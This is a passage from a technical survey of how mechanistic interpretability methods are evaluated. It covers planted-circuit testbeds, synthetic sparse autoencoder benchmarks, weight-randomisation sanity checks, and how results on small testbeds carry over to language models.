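In 2026, Tan and colleagues used planted circuits both to train a method and to score it. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses a graph neural network, which takes a graph as input and passes information between its connected parts. For each edge, GCL receives activations from a normal and an altered input, along with gradients, and predicts whether the edge belongs to the circuit. Once trained, it can be applied to new networks without a new search.

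A method like this could score well by recognising circuits it saw in training. Tan and colleagues therefore grouped networks with matching programs, behaviour or circuits, and never split a group between training and testing. They trained on 25 networks and tested on 16 others, 15 of them from InterpBench.

They also adapted PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks, which learns which edges to keep so that the output stays the same. It needs no known circuits, but has to start afresh on every network. They reran the five older methods for comparison:

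| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall | Mean distance from the network's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
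| Node subnetwork probing | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

Precision and recall are for circuits no larger than the planted one. The last column measures how far circuits of different sizes depart from the full network's performance, so lower is better. The AUROC for GCL comes from a slightly different version of GCL than the other figures, because the selection procedure chose a different version for each way of calculating the AUROC.

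The learned predictor is competitive, but not the best. In its main evaluation, which used ten fixed circuit sizes instead of all thresholds, EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by PGExplainer (0.950) and GCL (0.946). When Tan and colleagues stopped GCL from passing information between edges, its median fell to 0.926, so the graph structure seems to help a little. Using all thresholds changed the ranking of methods, with ACDC coming first and PGExplainer dropping to fifth.

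The methods look much worse on precision and recall than on AUROC. The median planted circuit contained only 5.7% of the edges. When the methods could keep at most as many edges as the planted circuit has, even the best missed about 40% of the true edges.

Plain EAP did far better than in 2024, which suggests that small gradients don't always severely impair it on networks of this kind. But some of the test networks were different, and Tan and colleagues used validation data to make choices such as whether a strongly negative score should count as important. Either difference might explain the improvement.

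The last column of the table gives evidence on whether circuits that behave like the network are also the right circuits. Edge subnetwork probing came second on behaviour, well ahead of plain EAP, but had a much lower AUROC. Their average precision, which summarises precision across circuit sizes, was nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. A researcher who judged the two methods only by behaviour would therefore have thought edge subnetwork probing far better, although it was at most slightly better at finding the planted edges.

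### Planted features

The InterpBench networks have too few features for a useful test of SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid this problem by doing without a network. They generate activations directly from 16,384 planted features, each of which is a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. An activation is the sum

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength (0 if it is inactive) and $b$ is a constant. About 34 features are active at a time.

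Several properties are meant to make the data realistic. There are far more features than dimensions, so their directions overlap. Some features are active on up to 40% of inputs and others on about one in 2,000. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 features form 128 trees that run from general to specific, as in "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not.

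The SAE receives only the activations. It has 4,096 hidden units, called *latents*, each with its own direction, and is trained to rebuild each activation from a few active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso deliberately use fewer latents than features because they expect SAEs for language models to have fewer latents than features too. They compare the trained SAE with the planted features in two ways.

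*Matched cosine similarity* measures how closely the latents' directions match the features' directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature to make the total similarity as high as possible, then averages the similarities of the pairs. A latent that points halfway between two perpendicular features scores only 0.71 with either.

*Firing F1* checks whether a latent is active at the right times. It matches each latent with the most similar feature and combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into

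$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Suppose a feature is active on 100 inputs, its latent is active on 90, and both are active on 72. Precision is 72/90 = 0.80, recall is 72/100 = 0.72, and F1 is about 0.76.

On this benchmark, an SAE's reconstruction accuracy, which researchers often use to judge SAEs, was a poor guide to whether it had found the features. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, which select latents one at a time to fit the part of the activations not yet reconstructed, had the most accurate reconstructions but did poorly on both feature scores. *Matryoshka* SAEs, which must also reconstruct the activations from only their first few latents, recovered the features best despite poor reconstruction.

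Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more and should be harder to separate. As expected, the matching pursuit SAEs recovered the features less well, but their reconstructions improved. The SAEs seem to use accidental overlaps between directions to fit an activation, even though these overlaps don't correspond to the features that produced it.

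No SAE had an F1 above about 0.88, while simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. So the information was in the activations, but the SAEs didn't separate it well enough. The shortage of latents is probably part of the reason, because it rewards an SAE for mixing several features in one latent. Overlapping directions are therefore probably not the only cause of the low scores. The scores still count against the method if language models create the same shortage.

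### Checking the usual SAE scores

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare SAEs on real models by indirect scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, used planted features to find out whether better SAEs actually get better scores. This is the check on the *test itself* that the case for known answers calls for. It covered three scores from SAEBench, the standard collection:

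- *Sparse probing* measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept, such as a text's language, from only *k* latents.
- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) removes the *N* latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as one profession. It measures how much more this harms that classifier than the classifiers for other classes.
- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for instance with only male doctors. It removes the *N* latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

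Chanin built versions of these tests for the planted features and applied them to 35 SAEs of five designs. With 4,096 latents, an SAE should learn roughly the 4,096 most common features, so he used the rarer ones as a control. Scores for the common features should rise with the quality of the SAE, while scores for the rare ones should not. These are the rank correlations with matched cosine similarity:

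| Score | Common features | Rare features (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single features, *k* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing for single features, *k* = 16 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, *N* = 10 | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, *N* = 500 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| SCR, *N* = 10 | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, *N* = 500 | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing performed well. Its main weakness is that it stops distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' matched cosine similarities ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

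At its usual setting of *N* = 10, TPP was unrelated to how well an SAE had recovered the common features. At the same setting, SCR gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs higher scores than a perfect "SAE" that Chanin built from the planted features, though it otherwise looks acceptable. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score worse.

Results on a real model are consistent with this. Chanin trained four SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 and scored them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents removed, both TPP and SCR fell as training continued, which would mean training makes an SAE worse. He advises against using either score.

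Chanin's first choice is a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. The results barely changed when he scored the same SAE several times, and the score distinguished very different SAEs. It worked less well for variants of one design, which is the comparison researchers usually want to make. He couldn't check two other scores against planted features, because they need natural language. One measures how well a language model can describe what activates a latent, and the other measures whether changing latents alters one fact about a person or place without altering others.

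### How scoring goes wrong

Tuning a method to the testbed can make it look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tried 46 versions of GCL and used the training networks to choose which one to report. The chosen version had a median AUROC of 0.946 on the test networks. Another version reached 0.962 on those networks, and they would have reported that figure if they had chosen by test results. Results on the training networks weren't very reliable for choosing a version either. One version averaged 0.931 on training networks held back for validation, but its median on the test networks was only 0.816.

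Testing on separate networks doesn't help if they were built the same way as the training networks. For most of the 16 InterpBench tasks, ACDC found the circuit in the compiled network at least as well as in the trained version, so testing only on compiled networks would make ACDC look somewhat better. SCR depends even more on the testbed. When Chanin varied the synthetic data, SCR's correlation with matched cosine similarity at its usual setting ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, so a score that passes on one set of planted features may fail on another.

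Scoring at too coarse a level can hide mistakes. Because the InterpBench answer key names only whole attention heads, Gupta and colleagues gave a method credit for a head if it found the head's *query*, *key* or *value*. The query and key determine where the head attends, and the value determines what it copies. In the fraction network, the head copies the marker and uses the positions to decide where to attend. A method that wrongly reported that the head uses the marker to decide where to attend would still get full marks for the connection between the marker and the head.

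A key can also be too detailed. Chanin points out that the concept "the letter L" might correspond to two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lower-case letter. Suppose both are equally common and an SAE has one latent that responds to either. If we match this latent with the capital, its recall is 1 but its precision is 1/2, so its F1 is 0.67. Combining the two letters is a mistake only if someone needs the SAE to separate them.

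A researcher can also find the right parts of a network but misdescribe what they do. For example, someone could find every edge of the fraction network's circuit, earn an AUROC of 1, and still wrongly claim that the head computes a count. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that InterpBench isn't suited to judging descriptions in words. Some methods produce a program instead. Tan and colleagues mention two, one that learns to recover RASP programs from the weights of compiled transformers and another that rewrites small trained transformers as RASP programs. A researcher can compare such a program with the planted one, though two differently written programs may describe the same algorithm.

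To score an explanation given in words, the evaluator can ask whoever proposes it to predict, without seeing the answer key, what the network will output after each of a series of swaps. The score is the share of correct predictions. The plausible rival explanations have to predict different outputs for these swaps, as averaging and counting do for swaps between positions.

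## How to rule out explanations that a random network would also yield

A high score supports an explanation only if the score would probably have been lower had the explanation been false. Researchers can check this directly only in networks built with a planted algorithm. Another check needs no known algorithm, so it works on any network, including a language model. The researcher randomises the network's weights, applies the same explanation method again and compares the scores. Random weights contain nothing the network learned, so if the method scores just as well on them, its score must come from something else, such as the inputs, the architecture or the method's own flexibility.

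### Saliency maps and edge detectors

An early use of this check concerned saliency maps, which highlight parts of an image. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised image classifiers in two ways:

- **Weights.** They replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back layer by layer. They also randomised single layers and left the rest alone.
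- **Labels.** They shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images, this network did no better than guessing.

They then compared the maps from the original and the randomised networks. Two of their measures were rank correlations between the pixels' values, one with the plus and minus signs and one without. The other two measured how similar the maps look as pictures. These are the results for random weights:

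| Method | What the map shows | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How much a small change in each pixel would change the class score | Map changes |
| GradCAM | The same, for regions in the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost none |
| Guided GradCAM | The product of the previous two | Almost none |
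| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Gradient multiplied by the pixel's value, or a refined version of this | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |

A small example shows how the last two can mislead. Take an image with four black background pixels, which have the value 0, and four white pixels, which have the value 1. Multiplying by the input makes the background 0 whatever the gradients are:

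| Pixel | Background (four pixels) | White 1 | White 2 | White 3 | White 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map from the trained network | 0 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Map from a random network | 0 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 |

The rank correlation between the two maps is 0, as expected for unrelated networks. It rises to 0.78 when the signs are ignored, because both maps highlight the white shape. Someone who looks only at which pixels the maps highlight might accept either one as an explanation.

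The maps that hardly changed look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues show why this can happen in a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which ReLU units around it are on. In a uniform area, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is the same too. At an edge, different units are on, so the gradient changes and the edge stands out even if the filter is random.

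Whether a method passes can depend on the images used in the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version, so the paper concludes that the test gives no reason to prefer either. The number of objects probably matters because, when an image contains a single object, a correct map and an edge detector highlight much the same pixels. With two objects, a correct map should leave one out. As with the marker swap in the fraction task, the test is informative only when the competing hypotheses predict different results.

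### A p-value for explanations

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it had tested a great many regions without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many interpretability methods have a similar problem, since they also return plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes a test that works for any method whose explanations can be scored:

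1. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score.
2. Make *B* randomised versions of the network.
3. Apply the whole method again to each of them, and record these scores too.
4. Calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose we use 99 random networks, and 4 of them match or beat the trained network's score. Then $p = (1 + 4)/(99 + 1) = 0.05$. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 5% chance of being in the top five. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself and prevents a p-value of 0. The test is valid for any number of random networks, but the p-value can't go below 0.048 with 20 of them or 0.01 with 99.

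In the third step, a method that searches for the best circuit or the best neurons has to repeat the search in every random network, because a flexible search may find something that looks good in any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues instead compared a circuit with random circuits in the *same* network. That comparison shows that the search beats an arbitrary choice of components, but a search in an untrained network might also do that.

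*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes. In the first experiment, probes predicted whether a film review was positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT, although the later layers showed a clear upward trend.

In a second experiment, the probes identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words, and random layers preserve it. Failing the test therefore undermines the claim that the network's training put the information there, but doesn't show that the information is missing.

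Testing many layers also requires a correction, as the salmon study showed. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so the usual cut-off of 0.05 is divided by 12, which gives about 0.004. With 100 random networks the p-value can't fall below 0.0099, so no layer could pass. The correction requires at least 239 random networks.

### Choosing what to randomise

The part that the researcher randomises determines which question the test answers:

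| What is random | Question |
|---|---|
| All weights | Does the score depend on anything the network learned? |
| All layers, but not the word vectors | Does it depend on what the layers learned to compute? |
| One layer or block | Does it depend on what this part learned? |
| The directions in which a layer stores its information (a random rotation) | Does it depend on individual neurons? |
| Training labels, followed by retraining | Does it depend on the real relationship between inputs and labels? |
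| Labels given to a probe | Does the probe find a real relationship between activations and labels? |

Researchers can also use an earlier checkpoint of the same network to see whether the score depends on what the network learned later. Most of these tests take little compute. Only shuffling the training labels requires retraining the network, and some of the others need only one run of the network on the data.

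The second row of the table matters for claims about "world models". In a third experiment, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The final trained layers were clearly better than the random ones, so they seem to have learned something about geography. But if they had been compared only with guessing, they would also have been credited with the information already in the word vectors.

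The normalised circuit score divides by the difference between the full network's performance and that of the fully ablated network. A random network can't do the task, so this difference is close to 0 and the score can take almost any value. A measure such as KL divergence avoids the division, but if a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, almost any circuit will match that output.

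### False explanations that pass

Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but it doesn't show that the explanation is true. For example, the claim that the averaging network counts is false, but it had an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% when all swaps stayed at the same position. If we tested this claim on 99 random networks, using the same components and swaps, their outputs would hardly ever be the right fractions, so the false claim would get a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 random networks.

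The test also can't distinguish between explanations that all depend on the learned weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the input, which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either node is on, so a circuit with only A or only B reproduces every output. Comparing the network with random versions of it would not make either circuit less convincing. We have to intervene on the nodes to show that something is missing, as with the backups in the indirect-object circuit. The paper calls ruling out results like the dead salmon "a low bar".

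People sometimes conclude too much from a passed test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to be easier to interpret and applies the layer-by-layer test to its saliency maps. The maps changed a great deal, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". But maps that highlighted the wrong regions could change just as much, as long as they depended on the weights.

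### Partly random sparse autoencoders

Explanations based on a sparse autoencoder (SAE) depend on two trained systems, the language model and the SAE, and researchers can randomise either. Randomising the model tests whether the features reflect anything it learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores for how interpretable the features are do not separate trained models from randomised ones.

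Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random. SAE's *encoder* determines which latents are active and how strongly, and its *decoder* gives each latent a direction. They compared normal SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns as usual.
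- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move only a limited distance, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder's weights are random and stay fixed. The SAE learns only the decoder and how strong a signal must be to activate each latent.

If the usual scores showed that an SAE has found real features, normal SAEs should beat these baselines easily. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with four scores. Two were *explained variance*, which measures reconstruction accuracy, and *sparse probing* with a single latent. In *automated interpretability*, one language model describes what activates a latent, and another uses the description to predict which texts will activate it. *Causal editing* tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

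These are the results for one SAE design on the middle layer of a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

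The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. No single baseline did well on everything. The highlighted figure for probing comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of probing, and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Three runs per SAE may have been too few to detect real differences in some of the other comparisons.

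A random baseline for sparse probing should have a random encoder, because probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder computes. The SAE with a frozen decoder has a fully trained encoder, so its high probing score is weak evidence about random features. The SAE with a frozen encoder scored 0.64, compared to 0.72 for the trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing, so a random encoder gets about three fifths of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The frozen encoder is also the relevant baseline for automated interpretability, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

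The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds, because its directions can still partly align with features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that they have practically no chance of lining up with a given feature, but this is true only of exact alignment. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point and still reach 0.6 with any feature at right angles to that point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a latent at 0.6 has learned a lot about the feature. Raising the required similarity to 0.95, which still allows 0.31 with a feature, lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68. With completely fixed directions, the score was 0.55.

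For anyone who claims that a new SAE design learns meaningful features, Korznikov and colleagues recommend the following protocol:

1. Train all three baselines alongside the new SAE, with the same data and settings.
2. Evaluate them on every score used to support the claim.
3. Repeat the training with several random seeds, if possible, to see whether the gaps are stable.
4. Look at the gap for each score separately instead of giving one overall verdict.

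For the frozen decoder, they recommend drawing random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. This makes the baseline harder to beat, but the baseline then contains some information about the model. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training a new design and three baselines, with three seeds each, would take about 144 hours.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

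In the simplest case, a researcher who measures IIA assigns each variable of the proposed algorithm to certain neurons. For more flexibility, she can instead train a function that transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates between inputs, and transform the result back into activations. The function has to be invertible, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be simple.

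In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without a limit on this function, practically any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that does the task. They assume that different inputs always produce different activations, that some activations in each layer lead to each possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

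To see why, suppose somebody wants to show that the averaging network counts. The network only has to give every input a different pattern of activations, which it does, so the function can do the counting itself by working as a lookup table from patterns to counts. When she swaps in a count of 3 at position 4, the counting algorithm predicts 3/4. The function then only has to turn the swapped coordinates back into activations that make the network output 3/4, such as those for x x x a.

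The proof covers only networks that can do the task, but in experiments a flexible function also matched the algorithm to networks that can't. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models of several sizes against a simple algorithm for indirect object identification, which notes the order of the names and picks the answer accordingly. With a flexible function, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights, measured on sentences not used to train the function. Under the test from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a perfect score that every random network also gets has a p-value of 1.

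A flexible function can also hide real differences between layers. In another experiment, a small network received four vectors and had to determine whether the vectors were equal within both the first pair and the last pair, or within neither. With linear functions, IIA was high in the early layers and much lower in the third, which suggested where the network computes the two comparisons. With a flexible function, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. But IIA for one algorithm, which copies the first vector, stayed at about 50% even with the flexible function. Sutter and colleagues think their function was too small for this algorithm, so some limits remain in practice.

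The obvious fix is to allow only linear functions, which can rotate the activations but can't carry out the algorithm themselves. On the language task, linear functions came close to 100% only on the fully trained model. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. For those concepts, allowing only linear functions could make a true explanation look false.

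Another reply is that a lookup table is an extreme case of overfitting, so the function should have to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues agree that their proof doesn't guarantee this, but their trained functions did work on new sentences of the same kind. The requirement would therefore need a harder test, for instance on sentences that have a different structure.

A third option is to report how complex the function has to be. Researchers who use probes have long faced the same problem, since a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise, or weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but have not agreed on a solution. The results of Sutter and colleagues suggest that complexity is informative. On a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, only the most flexible function reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training, while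 simpler ones reached it as the model learned the task. A researcher can therefore start with a linear function, make it more flexible step by step, and run each version on random networks too. At each step, the trained network's IIA is evidence about what it learned only if the random networks score clearly lower.

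## How far a result on a testbed carries over to language models

Researchers who test an explanation method on small networks usually want to use it on language models. If the method can't find a planted circuit in a tiny network, they may infer that it won't find circuits in a large one, and if it can, that it will work on the large one too. The inference from failure is usually more reliable than the inference from success, but neither is safe without further evidence.

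### When a failure carries over

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis". They argue that a method that can't recover accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. The term is slightly confusing, because a tiny network with a single task should be close to the best case for a method.

The argument holds only if any method that works on a language model would also work on a tiny network. This is plausible if the tiny network is an easier version of the same problem. But a testbed can also have unusual properties that make it harder. For example, the very small gradients in the InterpBench networks may have made them harder for some methods.

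It therefore helps to know why a method failed. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a case where the cause probably carries over to language models. A *transcoder* is a small network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, using only a few active features. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later layers. Researchers use cross-layer transcoders to trace circuits in language models. In a toy model with known Boolean logic, the cross-layer transcoder replaced multi-step circuits with sums of one-step circuits.

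Suppose layer 1 of a network computes A, and layer 2 uses A to compute B. The tool used to explain the network can have a layer 1 feature that supplies B's value to layer 2 directly. The explanation then omits the step from A to B, although its outputs still match the network's. The tool's training objective rewards this shortcut, and the same objective applies in a language model, so anyone who uses the tool there should check whether it has skipped steps.

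### The same methods on planted and real circuits

The most direct evidence on both inferences comes from running the same methods on both kinds of network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods on four language models, from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. They also trained one small network with a planted IOI circuit.

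The language models have no answer key, so the benchmark scores circuits by behaviour. If $f(C_k)$ is the normalised circuit score of a circuit with a share $k$ of the network's edges, the two measures are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) penalises any departure from the full model. If $f$ is 1.4 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.6 for the other half, CPR is a seemingly perfect 1.0, but CMD is 0.4. Mueller and colleagues estimate both metrics from ten circuit sizes.

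These are some of the results for IOI:

| Method | Planted circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: CMD (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: CMD | Gemma 2: CMD | Llama 3.1: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP with integrated gradients, on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
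| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Exact edge patching swaps each edge's value and measures the effect, which EAP only estimates. It did worse than random scores on the planted circuit but better than every other method on GPT-2 small, so it would have been wrong to infer from the first result that it would fail on GPT-2 small. Information flow routes, which compare vectors for similarity instead of intervening, did well on the planted circuit but worse than random on Gemma and Llama, so it would also have been wrong to infer that they would succeed on those models.

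The benchmark tested ten methods, counting variants separately, on the planted network, GPT-2 and Qwen. The methods' ranking on the planted network has a rank correlation of about 0.65 with their ranking on Qwen, but about 0 with their ranking on GPT-2. Leaving out exact patching raises the correlation with GPT-2 only to about 0.35.

This is one planted network. AUROC measures accuracy on the edges themselves, while CMD measures behaviour and gives little weight to small circuits. If every circuit with up to 1% of the edges failed completely and all larger ones were perfect, CMD would be only about 0.01.

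The score of 0.28 is also suspicious because it is well below the 0.5 expected by chance, so exact patching must have ranked the true edges systematically low. Some true edges may have had strongly negative effects, which would put them at the bottom of the ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest two other possible reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together. The score is therefore not enough to conclude that the method can't find planted circuits.

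A second part of the benchmark tests whether methods can locate a variable of a proposed algorithm, and mostly scores them by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). One variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. On Llama, the best layer reached 91% with *distributed alignment search*, which uses the algorithm to learn which directions to swap. Selected neurons reached 73%, and features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reached 65%. Across the tasks, SAE features were no better than neurons.

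No method convincingly found the "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition. Mueller and colleagues point out that the models may not have such a variable, or may encode it non-linearly. If we had built the variable into the network, we would know that the methods had missed it. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on the benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved the scores for locating variables. But a flexible mapping can reach a high IIA even on random networks, so researchers would need to run the same methods on random networks before counting these gains as better explanations.

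### What testbeds lack

The benchmark shows that a method's ranking can change between a planted network and a language model, but it doesn't show which difference between the two causes the change. Testbeds like InterpBench lack at least four things that language models have: superposition, redundancy, parts shared between tasks, and natural language.

The evidence is clearest for superposition, because greater overlap between the planted features in SynthSAEBench made some SAEs worse at recovering them. Superposition may matter less for tracing circuits than many researchers have assumed, since Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as SAE features.

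Redundancy should be a problem for any method that removes one edge at a time, and strict interchange training can hide this problem because it discourages backups. But exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 small, where the published IOI circuit includes backups, so we can't assume that redundancy will always reverse a testbed result.

There is less evidence about parts of a network that several tasks share. Each InterpBench network has only one circuit, and Gupta and colleagues suggest planting many circuits in the same network. An explanation of a shared part can fail outside the task it was developed on, because a neuron with a clear role in that task may respond to something else in other text.

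The effect of natural language is hard to isolate because the language models in the benchmark are also larger and more redundant than the planted network. Testing it requires networks that process real text and whose internals researchers partly understand.

### The Sparse Transformer

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained 35 small language models on simple children's stories. The models have five layers and differ in the width of their MLPs and how many neurons can be active at once. The main model has 8,192 neurons per MLP and keeps only the 8 most active at each position.

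Korznikov and colleagues call the computational units "known" in two senses. First, the output of each MLP is exactly a sum of eight vectors, one per active neuron, which anyone can read from the weights. Second, they used automated interpretability scores to check that the neurons have recognisable meanings. A sample of 100 neurons averaged 0.87, compared to 0.61 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.50 for guessing.

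The first sense is weaker than it sounds, because every MLP's output is a sum of its neurons' vectors, though here only eight contribute at a time. The second sense depends on an automated score rather than on anything the builders put in. Nobody planted an algorithm in the model, so it can provide ground truth for features but not for circuits.

Korznikov and colleagues used it to compare SAEs with transcoders. For each neuron in one layer, they found the most similar direction each method had learned. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE, while 8,192 random directions in the model's 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder also scored higher with other sparsity rules and other numbers of active features.

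But a transcoder has almost the same structure as the sparse MLP it imitates, which gives it an advantage it wouldn't have with an ordinary dense MLP. The transcoder variants keep this advantage, since they change only how the transcoder selects its active features. The result is good evidence that SAEs can miss features even when few are active, but weaker evidence that transcoders would outperform SAEs on an ordinary language model.

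The models also allow a controlled study of superposition. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. Roughly 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of each dense neuron's role, so researchers can look up which sparse neurons a dense neuron combines.

Sparsity makes a model of a given width less capable. The main model's MLPs are eight times as wide as those of the dense model with the same loss. Within the range tested, reducing the active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. Nobody has shown that this holds for much larger models.

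### Transformers with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the connections sparse instead. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

For each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance when they replaced everything outside it with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss on its training data. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance.

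One circuit uses an algorithm much like the averaging in the fraction task. It marks every opening bracket, averages the markers over the text so far, and compares the average with a threshold to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.02 among 100. The explanation therefore predicts that the model will close long nested lists with too few brackets, an error that length would not cause in a model that kept an exact count.

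Gao and colleagues confirmed this on the full model, not just the circuit. They also made the model add an extra bracket to a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment. Dense models of similar capability failed on long lists too, so averaging is a good hypothesis about them, but other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

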